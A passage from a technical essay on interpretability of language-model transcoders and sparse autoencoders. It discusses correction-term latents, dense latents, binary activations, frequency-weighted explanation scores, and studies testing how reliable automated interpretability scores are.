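The last figure matches the full adapter, and the responses regained about three quarters of their length. So the two groups work together, which a score that tests latents one at a time cannot detect. A description such as "the token that opens the user's turn" could predict a formatting latent's activity perfectly without indicating that the latent helps produce hesitation much later in the response.

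Finally, Hu and colleagues tested the latents on the fine-tuned model itself by subtracting the latents' output at half strength, since full strength made the model write incoherent text. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell slightly. This supports the view that the group corresponds to something in the real model, but not that each of the 5,600 latents does.

### The latents an average leaves out

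All the scores above are averages, which can stay high even when some latents are useless as explanations. Suppose that interpretable features score 0.85 and correction terms score 0.55. If correction terms make up 5% of a dictionary, they lower its average only from 0.85 to 0.835. That drop is smaller than the difference Paulo and colleagues found between a plain and a skip transcoder on Pythia-160M. Yet an attribution graph with 50 randomly chosen latents would contain about two or three correction terms.

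A low average is just as ambiguous. An average of 0.71 could mean that every adapter latent is somewhat vague and scores about 0.71, or that 60% score 0.85 and the other 40% score no better than chance. In the first case every label in a graph would be slightly unreliable, while in the second many labels would be good and the rest worthless.

Only the spread of the scores can separate these cases. Paulo and colleagues show a narrower spread for transcoders than for SAEs, which is better evidence against a large group of bad latents than the higher average is. For adapters, the spread would be hard to interpret because the test uses only ten texts per latent. If the judge always picks five, a latent's score can only be a multiple of 0.2 from 0 to 1. A single low score may therefore be due to chance, although averages over thousands of latents are still precise.

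Hu and colleagues left latents out of the average explanation score if they were active on fewer than about 22 tokens out of the 37 million examined. A latent that is active very often counts only once in the average, although it appears in many more graphs. Weighting each score by the latent's frequency corrects for this, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports both the weighted and unweighted averages for skip transcoders.

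Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, looked more closely at the latents that are hard to describe. They first tried to describe latents from the weights alone. For each latent, they looked for tokens whose vectors align unusually well with its encoder vector, added tokens that activate connected latents in earlier layers, and kept the tokens that activated the latent when the model read them. This worked for 58.8% of the transcoder latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B.

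The other latents may still be meaningful, since a latent that depends on context will fail this test however clear its meaning is. But ordinary descriptions, which a language model writes from texts that activate the latent, also scored poorly on them. So the latents with good scores are largely the same ones that are tied to particular tokens. A transcoder could get a respectable average score from its many single-word latents even if its latents for more complicated patterns, which researchers are more likely to need explained, had poor descriptions.

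To find out whether a latent has several meanings, Golimblevskaia and colleagues took 100 texts that activated it and recorded which earlier latents and attention heads caused the activation in each. They then grouped texts with similar causes. In Gemma 2 2B, latents averaged 1.05 groups in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21.

We would expect a correction term to have several groups of causes, but a latent with a single meaning can have them too. For example, one latent in layer 12 is active on references to things the text has already mentioned. One description covers all of its texts, but they fell into several groups because "the", "this" and "the former" point back in different ways. The number of groups also depends on the settings of the grouping method. The 4.5 groups in layer 7 are therefore a reason to examine those latents, but they should not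 be read as a count of the latents' meanings.

When the explainer was given only the parts of each text that had caused the activation, far fewer latents received very unclear descriptions. At least some of the low scores in earlier tests were therefore due to the explainer, not the latents.

One bad latent can make a model much worse at a task, as Dunefsky and colleagues found with GPT-2 small. They gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", for which it should predict a later year. In a transcoder for one layer, they kept only the latents whose activations varied most across the prompts and set the others to zero. With fewer than 24 latents, the model did better than with the same number of neurons, but adding the 24th latent caused a sharp drop in performance.

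That latent raised the probability of all two-digit years about equally, instead of raising the later ones more. It may have been a correction term, offsetting other latents that the experiment had removed, but Dunefsky and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest only that its uniform effect may explain the drop. The latent's score would barely have affected an average over the whole dictionary.

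## Latents that fire very often

Most latents are active on fewer than one token in a thousand, but many dictionaries also contain a few dense latents, which are active on at least a tenth of all tokens. These are the first latents to check for correction terms, because few concepts appear that often, whereas a latent that corrects errors in many unrelated contexts is active in all of them. If it corrects errors in 200 separate contexts that each make up 0.1% of the text, it is active on 20% of tokens. In a full attribution graph for a 20-token prompt, a latent that is active on half of all tokens adds about ten nodes, while most latents add none.

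The labels on dense latents can be badly wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists latents that are active on more than 90% of tokens. One is labeled as representing symbols and formatting in programming languages, which might just be compatible with such a high frequency. Another is labeled as representing mentions of climate change, but it is active on over 96% of tokens.

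Transcoders have dense latents too. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines transcoders for a model that reads images and text, using 10,000 examples from a collection of captioned photographs. Of 40,960 active latents, 45 were active on every token and four were active on only one. About half were active on 21 to 100 different tokens. This is limited evidence of mixed meanings, because a latent for "outdoors" could be active on "the", "man" and "runs" in the caption of one photograph and still mean one thing.

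A latent that fires often isn't necessarily a correction term, because many properties a language model has to represent apply to a large share of tokens, such as being a noun or being far from the end of a sentence. A correction term can also fire rarely. For example, one that fires in only three contexts, each making up 0.1% of the text, is active on 0.3% of tokens and would not stand out.

### Activations of zero or one

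Polysemanticity can also hide in a latent's weak activations. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose show an example in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. In the top seven tenths of its activation range, the latent is active inside documentation strings in Python code. In the bottom three tenths, it is active on a wide range of text that isn't code. They tried to prevent this by allowing only two activation values, 0 and 1. Their binary transcoder is a skip transcoder with one step added after TopK: every positive value becomes 1, so an active latent always adds its whole decoder vector and never a fraction of it. (A step function has no useful slope for training to follow, so they substitute the slope of a smooth curve.)

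To see why this might help, suppose the errors are (6,0) on legal text and (2,0) on both recipes and chess notation. With free activations, one shared latent removes all of the squared error, 36 + 4 + 4 = 44, while a latent for legal text alone removes 36. A binary latent that fires in all three contexts has to write the same vector in each. The best such vector is the average error, about (3.3,0), which removes only 33.3, so the latent for legal text alone is better. But if all three contexts need the same correction, the shared latent works just as well with binary activations.

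Quirke and colleagues trained binary and ordinary skip transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, using three random seeds per setting. They scored 100 latents from each of four layers. Llama 3.1 described each latent from 40 excerpts of 256 tokens and judged 50 active and 50 inactive texts.

The binary transcoders matched or beat the ordinary ones on average fuzzing score at every layer and every $k$. But they had higher reconstruction error and worsened the model's predictions more when they replaced the MLP layer.

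The binary transcoder had higher scores, but it also had a new kind of bad latent, one that fires very often. In layer 9, its most frequent latent was active on more than half of tokens, while no latent of the ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues could find no pattern in one such latent, which was active throughout passages on weight loss, a cyclone forecast and the visitor centre of the US Capitol.

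### Weighting scores by frequency

A plain average hides latents like these. Take a dictionary of 100 latents in which 99 score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, and one scores 0.5 and is active on 50%. The plain mean is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.9 + 0.5}{100} = 0.896$$

Now weight each score $s_i$ by the latent's firing rate $p_i$, the share of tokens on which it is active:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{99 \times 0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{99 \times 0.001 + 0.5} \approx 0.57$$

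The denominator of the weighted mean is the dictionary's L0, here about 0.6. The weighted mean is therefore the expected score of a randomly chosen activation on ordinary text, while the plain mean is the expected score of a randomly chosen latent in the dictionary. The single dense latent accounts for 83% of all activations. For a reader of attribution graphs, the weighted mean of 0.57 is less misleading than the plain mean.

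The weighted mean is also much less stable. If one latent in a hundred is dense, a random sample of 100 latents contains no dense ones about 37% of the time, and the weighted mean is then 0.90. Averaging over layers and seeds reduces this instability but doesn't remove it.

With frequency weighting, the binary transcoders for SmolLM2-135M lost their advantage, and the ordinary ones often scored slightly higher. The results differed for the larger SmolLM2-1.7B.

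| F1 score, SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain mean | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, plain mean | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary transcoders led on all four measures, although weighting latents by how often they fire reduced the lead on detection from 0.17 to 0.03. These figures come from a single seed, so they don't overturn the result from the smaller model, but they are a reason not to claim that binary activations never help under this weighting. Weighting also lowered the ordinary transcoders' fuzzing score by 0.12, so their frequent latents score worse than their rare ones too, even though their activations aren't restricted to 0 or 1.

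Quirke and colleagues suggest that training moved the information that weak activations would have held into dense latents that nobody can describe. If so, removing polysemanticity from one place only makes it reappear in another, and they suspect, but don't claim to prove, that it can't be eliminated. This experiment alone doesn't establish that, because the dense latents could have another source. An ordinary latent can represent a quantity that varies by degree, such as how far into a sentence a token is. A binary transcoder has to represent such a quantity with several on-off latents, some of which would have to fire on a large share of tokens. Those latents would be hard to describe individually even if training had pushed nothing unrelated into them. Quirke and colleagues also note that some concepts are best expressed as continuous values, and they propose mixing binary and continuous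 latents in one dictionary.

They also asked whether latents with low scores matter less to the model. They sorted all the latents of a binary transcoder for layer 9 by fuzzing score and divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations. Then they set each group to zero in turn and measured how much the model's next-token loss rose. Almost every group had nearly the same effect, but two groups near the top of the score range had a larger one.

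The experiment rules out the idea that a researcher could delete the latents with low scores without changing the model's predictions. It doesn't show that the badly described latents contribute as much to the real computation as most of the well described ones, because removing correction terms would also raise the loss, as with the adapter latents. Removing equal numbers of activations also doesn't guarantee removing equal amounts of output, since the decoder vectors of these transcoders can have any length.

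### Why detection fails on dense latents

A low detection score is weak evidence about a dense latent, because the latent fires somewhere in almost every text. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the probability that it fires at least once in a text of $n$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Share of tokens on which the latent is active | Texts of 32 tokens with an activation | Texts of 256 tokens with an activation |
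|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 23% |
| 1% | 28% | 92% |
| 10% | 97% | Practically all |
| 50% | Practically all | Practically all |

Real activations come in clusters, so the true figures are lower, but the problem remains. A balanced test needs as many inactive texts as active ones. For a dense latent, the researcher may not find 50 inactive texts, and then the latent is left out of the average. If there are 50, they are likely to be odd, such as tables of numbers or text in a foreign language, and the judge may be able to tell them apart from the active texts for reasons unrelated to the description.

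A correct description can also fail. Suppose a latent is active on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and is described that way. Nearly every text contains such words, so the judge accepts all 100 texts, including the 50 on which the latent was inactive. Accepting every text gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A correction term that is active just as often would get the same scores.

Tests on single tokens avoid this shortage as long as the inactive tokens come from the same texts as the active ones. Fuzzing loses that advantage if its incorrect examples come only from texts where the latent never fires, because a latent that fires very often has few such texts.

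### The case for dense SAE latents

The best evidence against treating density as a defect comes from SAEs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. These SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, the vector to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output.

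Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each latent:

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If another latent's encoder and decoder vectors are both nearly opposite to those of latent $i$, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but no such duplicates were found.

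Pairs like this are what one would expect if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. An activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs one latent for each sign:

$$q = \mathrm{ReLU}(q) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-q)$$

Such a quantity is rarely exactly zero, so one latent or the other can be active on nearly every token.

Sun and colleagues then found the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a layer 25 SAE, which is the set of all vectors that can be made by combining their directions. They removed that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

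This is evidence against the idea that dense latents are a general by-product of training. If SAEs learned them to reduce whatever error remained, the second SAE should have learned new ones, since it had errors too. The test shows that something in that part of the model's activations leads SAEs to learn dense latents, but because it covers the subspace as a whole, it doesn't show whether any particular latent has a meaning of its own.

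*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, reports that SAEs trained with different random seeds learned the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. The individual latents may be an arbitrary choice of axes for that subspace. If so, there is no reason to expect a description of a single latent to make sense.

For some of the dense latents, Sun and colleagues did find a role. They describe six classes.

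| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The idea under discussion at that point in the text | Steering shifts what the model writes about |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in them |
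| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" | AUC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | The direction in which the activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

One could easily mistake the context-binding latents for correction terms, although they are a working part of the model. In one text, a pair of them seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The texts that activate either latent would therefore appear to have little in common.

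To test the pair's effect, Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other. A language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. It found 4% of the continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. So the two latents may act as slots that the model fills with whatever the current text is about. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents instead represent some general property that nobody has named.

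The nullspace latents look even less interpretable. Their activations follow no visible pattern, and the tokens they promote are mostly junk that was rare in training. Yet they make up 40% of the dense latents in layer 25. When Sun and colleagues removed one such latent's direction, the model's uncertainty about the next token changed far more than when they removed random latents. The effect shrank when they froze the model's normalisation step, which rescales the whole vector, so the model seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

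"Features, not bugs" is a strong title for these results, because Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents and expect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Labeling a class of latents "principal-component" also doesn't explain what they mean, since we can know that a latent points in the direction of greatest variance without knowing what that direction is for.

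### A separate path for dense structure

In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith proposed penalising dense latents during training. A commenter on their post objected that these latents might be the axes of a truly dense subspace, in which case splitting them into rarer latents could raise explanation scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. Sun and colleagues' retraining test makes this objection hard to dismiss.

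In 2026, Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, proposed giving the dense structure a path of its own. Beside the SAE they placed a small linear map that squeezes the activations through $r$ numbers and expands them again. With $A$ as the matrix that compresses and $B$ as the one that expands, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = BAx + (\text{output of the SAE})$$

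The path has no latents and no sparsity. It can represent only $r$ directions, which prevents it from replacing the latents entirely. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, adding this path with $r = 24$, about 1% of the vectors' 2,304 dimensions, cut the number of dense latents by up to 84%, and the remaining latents became better at classifying text.

Removing the path's share of the activations raised the model's next-token loss 7.5-fold. Removing the 24 directions of greatest variance, which are geometrically almost the same as the path, raised it only 2.8-fold, and removing the 787 sparse latents best aligned with the path raised it 2.9-fold. Deng and colleagues also found that removing the path's share reduced accuracy in recognising the topic of exam questions from 98.7% to chance, whereas removing 2,048 topic-related latents made almost no difference.

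Deng and colleagues conclude that the path holds a compact "computational scaffold" that sparse dictionaries represent inefficiently. The topic test is more informative than the increase in loss, because it shows that the path holds information one would like to read. The increase in loss is harder to interpret because language models produce a few enormous values, known as massive activations, on certain tokens, and removing these can wreck a model's output whatever they mean. Deng and colleagues find that the path captures the dimensions with such outliers.

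*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines how these values affect an SAE. In the middle layers of ten models, the values put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE could represent that direction with one latent that points along it, or with several latents that each point partly along it and cancel one another elsewhere. For example, two latents with decoder vectors $(a,b)$ and $(a,-b)$, each of length 1, can write $(c,0)$ if each has an activation of $c/2a$. Their activations add up to $c/a$, which is about $3.2c$ when $a^2$ is 0.1, whereas a single latent needs only $c$. A penalty on activations therefore favours the single latent, while TopK favours neither solution as long as both fit within $k$.

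With TopK, each SAE had between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned latents, about 1% of the total, and different seeds produced different ones. Delisle and Tan call them tiles. To check that the tiles cancel, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most, which are mainly tiles in the affected models. They removed only the part of each latent's output that lies outside the main direction. In four models, this caused 88–100% of the damage caused by removing the latents entirely.

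Tiles are the clearest measured case of latents that exist to make up for one another's errors, and they are not always dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, they are active almost exclusively on the first token of a text, so a search for correction terms limited to dense latents would miss them.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the main direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards, which resembles a rank-one path. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the 50 most important latents then recurred with another seed, up from 4–39.5%. Explanation scores for the most important latents also rose in those models, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where they fell. They also fell in Gemma 2 2B, where the main direction was less dominant. On Pythia-1.4B, the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with one pair of explainer and judge, and from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two models swapped roles.

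### What changes in a transcoder

All the evidence for paths and pairs comes from SAEs on the residual stream. A transcoder only has to produce what one MLP layer adds, so some of these problems are less likely. For example, massive activations come from early MLP layers and then stay in the residual stream. A transcoder for one of those early layers has to reproduce them and could well learn tiles. A transcoder for a later layer receives them as input but may not have to output them.

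The opposite pairs found among dense SAE latents don't seem to carry over to transcoders. In April 2025, Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic looked at the ten densest latents in Ameisen and colleagues' 30-million-latent cross-layer transcoder, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found no opposite pairs. The two latents with the most complementary meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson see no reason to expect opposite pairs in a transcoder, because two opposite SAE latents describe one line in the model's activations, while two opposite transcoder latents would be two computations with opposite effects.

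They found plausible meanings for six of the ten, including content words, newlines and commas. They suspect that all ten have some role, because training didn't split them into rarer latents even though so many were available. The post is an informal note about ten latents in one model, but it is the most direct evidence that a dense transcoder latent can be interpretable.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder latents which nearly copy one of the model's own neurons are active, on average, more than ten times as often as other latents. A frequent latent in a late layer is therefore more likely than a rare one to correspond to something in the model. Weighting scores by frequency gives these copies more influence, so a low weighted mean may partly reflect polysemantic neurons that the transcoder has copied faithfully. The copies are active on only about a third as many tokens as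 the neurons they copy, so most of them need not be dense by Sun and colleagues' definition.

Nobody has tested the low-rank path of Deng and colleagues in a transcoder, but a skip transcoder already has a similar linear path, with no limit on the number of directions. That path may be why Quirke and colleagues found no latent active on more than 10% of tokens in their ordinary skip transcoder for layer 9. They didn't examine a transcoder without the path, so this is only a guess. Even if the path was capturing dense structure, it didn't stop the binary transcoder from learning latents that were active on half of all tokens.

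Such a path has a practical advantage over an error node. Because it is linear, the effect of an earlier latent through it can be traced. If $L$ is the path's matrix, then, with the normalisation steps held fixed, latent $i$ affects a later latent $j$ through the path by

$$z_i(x)\,\bigl(e_j \cdot L\,d_i\bigr)$$

where only $z_i$ depends on the text. An attribution graph could therefore include the path's influence without giving it a node of its own. The reader would see that one latent affects another, but would still have no description of what the path computes in between.

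## How far explanation scores can be trusted

An explanation score can give a false pass, where a correction term scores high, or a false failure, where a latent with one clear meaning scores low. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 give evidence on how often these errors occur. They tested SAE latents and ordinary neurons, but the scores work the same way on transcoder latents.

Explanation scores can be used to compare two dictionaries even if individual scores are wrong, as long as the averages are off by about the same amount in both. To check whether one latent is a correction term, that latent's own score has to be right.

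### High scores without the description

Chen asked how well a simple rule could do on fuzzing tests if it used only how the items were built and ignored both the description and the text. The data were 1,001 tests stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small.

In these tests, correct and wrong items can be told apart by the number of marks. The software leaves the weakest active tokens in correct items unmarked, but it counts them when it sets the number of marks for wrong items, which is the average number of active tokens in the correct ones. Wrong items therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, and every wrong item in a test has the same number. The position of the marks also helps to identify the correct items, because the software cuts each active text so that the strongest activation is usually in the middle.

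| Judge or rule | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models that read the description | 0.838 |
| Reject items with the wrong items' number of marks | 0.969 |
| Accept items whose middle token is marked | 0.979 |

The counting rule needs the number of marks in the wrong items as an input. A version that uses the largest number of marks in the test instead scored 0.905. On 500 further latents, that version scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844.

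Chen found little sign that judges relied on these cues. If they did, fuzzing would be useless for finding correction terms, because a latent active on legal text, recipes and chess notation could score 0.97 like any other, even when described only as "legal text". Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted correct items 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, but for Llama 3.1 70B the difference was only 4 points, which could be chance. Neither model seemed to count marks. When Chen gave the wrong items the same patterns of marks as the correct ones, both rules fell to chance, while Llama's score changed by only 0.001.

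So the cues probably didn't inflate these scores by much, at least for Llama. But because of the cues, a rule that ignores the description can score above 0.84 on fuzzing, so a score of 0.84 doesn't by itself show that a description is good. Chen also found no evidence that the cues change which latents or dictionaries score higher, although the test for latents was weak.

Simulation has similar problems. Predicting activity only on the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.732 on Neuronpedia's short excerpts, but 0.003 on longer texts cut at random places. On those longer texts, Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

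In detection, the judge sees text without marks, so it can't rely on counting them. On 50 latents, Jev had a balanced accuracy of 0.803 with the real descriptions and 0.504 with shuffled ones. This is a small test with one judge, but good evidence that detection scores depend on the content of the descriptions.

A correction term can also pass the shuffling test. For the three-context latent, a perfect judge would score 0.67 with "legal text" and 0.50 with an unrelated description. Shuffling can show that a description is informative about a latent, but the description may still miss most of what activates the latent.

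### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained SAEs on the resulting models. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They then scored 100 latents from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing.

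For the largest model, the scores from trained and randomised networks overlapped, but for the smallest, randomised networks scored worse. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with random noise, so the same token had a different vector every time it appeared. Scores for that control were near chance.

A random network can still score well because it treats the same token consistently. The word "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector, and random layers preserve much of the difference between that vector and others, so an SAE can learn a latent for "Tuesday". To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones.

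A latent that is active only on "Tuesday" does have one meaning, so its high score is correct, and the experiment doesn't show that polysemantic latents score well. It does undermine the use of a high score as evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned. It also undermines comparisons between methods, because a dictionary of single-word latents can score as well as one with more abstract latents. The noise control is mildly reassuring for anyone looking for correction terms, since the score dropped when there was nothing to describe. A correction term is a harder case, though, because its activity is predictable within each of its contexts.

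Tests with known answers separate trained from random networks much better than explanation scores do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one in which researchers tried to reconstruct the board from the SAE latents of models of chess games. The latents scored 0.85 when the model was trained and 0.01 when it was random. Ordinary text has no known answers to test against. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can fail to show anything extra that SAEs learn from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra. They recommend reporting a random-network baseline and a measure of how abstract the latents are.

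### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B under three restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors keep their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder vector can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.
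- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors keep their random starting values.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE, using up to 15 of each latent's strongest activating examples. It then judged whether each latent was active on 50 texts that activated it at varying strengths and 50 random texts that did not. Average accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for one with a soft-frozen decoder.

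The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because a latent could still learn a large part of a feature's direction. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting vector is almost perpendicular to any given feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the unfrozen parts of the SAE were still trained in all three versions.

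An explanation score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, not on what the latent writes. A latent could be active only on mentions of future dates, and so score well, while writing a direction that is mostly noise. Other latents would then have to cancel the noise. Detection and fuzzing can't reveal this cancellation, however well researchers choose the texts.

The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for correction terms, because its random encoder vectors leave each latent's activations largely to chance. Most of its latents scored low, but about 30% still scored above 0.7, which makes 0.7 a poor pass mark. Some of those high scores may be accurate, since a random direction can happen to pick out a group of related words.

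These results are a bigger problem for comparisons between methods. If an SAE with nearly random decoder vectors scores within 0.02 of an ordinary one, a difference of that size between two ordinary SAEs means little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes an audit of SAE benchmarks in which automated interpretability scores had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8, compared with at least 5.4 for the most reliable test of whether latents can detect a named concept.

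Random and trained decoders differ more clearly in tests that depend on what latents write. In one such test, researchers edited a few latents in GPT-2 small to reproduce a known change in its behaviour, and an SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than SAEs with trained decoders. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the same controls would work for transcoders, but they haven't run them and don't claim the gaps would be the same.

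### How much depends on the pipeline

A single latent's score can also change a lot when a researcher repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues took SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and varied one choice at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of active examples, the explainer, or the wording of the description. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

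where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score when the choice changes. An ICC of 1 means that the choice makes no difference. They call anything below 0.5 poor.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
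| Draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection scores stay consistent when only the explainer or the wording changes, but drawing new examples gives an almost unrelated ranking of the latents. The ten latents with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the best ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Simulation and purity scores were also unreliable across draws, with intraclass correlation coefficients slightly below zero. Fuzzing scores are unreliable even when the description is only paraphrased.

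Average scores were much steadier. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four corpora as different as Wikipedia and computer code. Comparing dictionaries can therefore still be useful if both go through the same pipeline. Comparing scores from different papers is much riskier. Across three types of SAE, the type explained at most 11% of the variance in scores. That maximum was for detection on Apertus, where the corpus explained 50%.

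Of the four studies, this one does the most damage to the check for correction terms, because that check is about single latents. But there are two reasons not to dismiss single-latent scores altogether. The ICC depends on how much the latents really differ, so it can be low with modest noise if most of them are about equally good. Also, the tests used only ten active texts per latent, chosen from the strongest, and averaging over more draws reduces the noise. If the errors in separate draws are independent, the reliability of an average over $K$ draws is

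$$\frac{K\cdot\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(K-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

For detection, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 14 draws (140 active texts) per latent on Pythia and about 40 draws (400 active texts) per latent on Apertus.

Disagreement between corpora may even be useful. A description of the three-context latent as "legal text" will score well on court documents and badly on a cookery website. Van der Ben and colleagues accept that some of the variation between corpora may come from specialised or polysemantic latents. But specialisation can't easily explain the poor agreement they also found between the Pile and C4, two corpora of general web text.

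### Other reasons a correction term can pass

A sound pipeline can still pass a correction term if the inactive texts are too easy. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of a latent's active texts and 10% of random inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. If the latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, about 3% of ordinary 32-token texts activate it. In 1,000 such texts, the result would be:

| | Texts | Accepted by the judge |
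|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 30 | 27 |
| Latent inactive | 970 | 97 |

The judge accepts 124 texts, but the latent is active in only 22% of them. A description can therefore have an excellent score even when most texts that seem to fit it don't activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues used random inactive texts, so their scores of 0.88 and 0.90 may hide many descriptions that are too broad.

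Harder inactive texts matter even more when the explainer sees examples from the whole activation range, because its descriptions can then be too broad. Van der Ben and colleagues note this risk in their review of earlier work. They add that explainers given more examples score slightly higher, perhaps only because their descriptions are more general.

If an unrelated context makes up only a tenth of a latent's active texts, it lowers the score too little for the latent to fail any sensible pass mark. The evidence of it is in the active texts that the judge missed, which would all come from that context if the judge were perfect. A random sample of 90 active texts has a 95% chance of including at least five from that context, which should be enough for a person to notice. A sample of ten has a 35% chance of including none.

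### Why a meaningful latent can fail

The simplest cause of a false failure is a weak explainer. On 49 latents, Chen found that descriptions by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.098 higher on simulation than those by GPT-3.5 Turbo for short excerpts, and 0.062 higher for longer texts, though the second difference could be due to chance. Detection appears less sensitive to the choice of explainer, with ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85, but two explainers can miss the same pattern.

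Explanation scores also depend on the judge. With the same latents, descriptions and texts, Llama 3.1 8B got a simulation score of 0.194 and Jev got 0.331. Judges can also fail for trivial reasons. In one of Chen's experiments, 25% of the replies from Gemma 3 27B were in a format the software couldn't read. Counting those as wrong answers would have lowered the scores of good descriptions.

Some concepts are spread over many tokens. Suppose a latent is active throughout any passage in which a narrator is lying. No single word shows this, and a 32-token excerpt may not either. The problem is probably worse in later layers, where Heap and colleagues found latents less tied to single tokens. Fuzzing is especially unsuitable for such latents because it tests whether particular marked words fit the description. Detection with longer texts gives both the explainer and the judge a better chance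 of recognizing the concept. However, scores from texts of different lengths aren't comparable. In Chen's simulation tests, going from 17 to 64 tokens lowered the score by about 0.08 for the same latents and descriptions.

Latents that are best described by their output, like EleutherAI's latent for female pronouns, can fail any test based only on where they are active. They need a separate test of how they affect what the model writes.

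### A minimum design

The following design is for checking individual latents, such as those in one attribution graph. It uses detection because detection is less sensitive to wording and has no marks that could reveal the answer.

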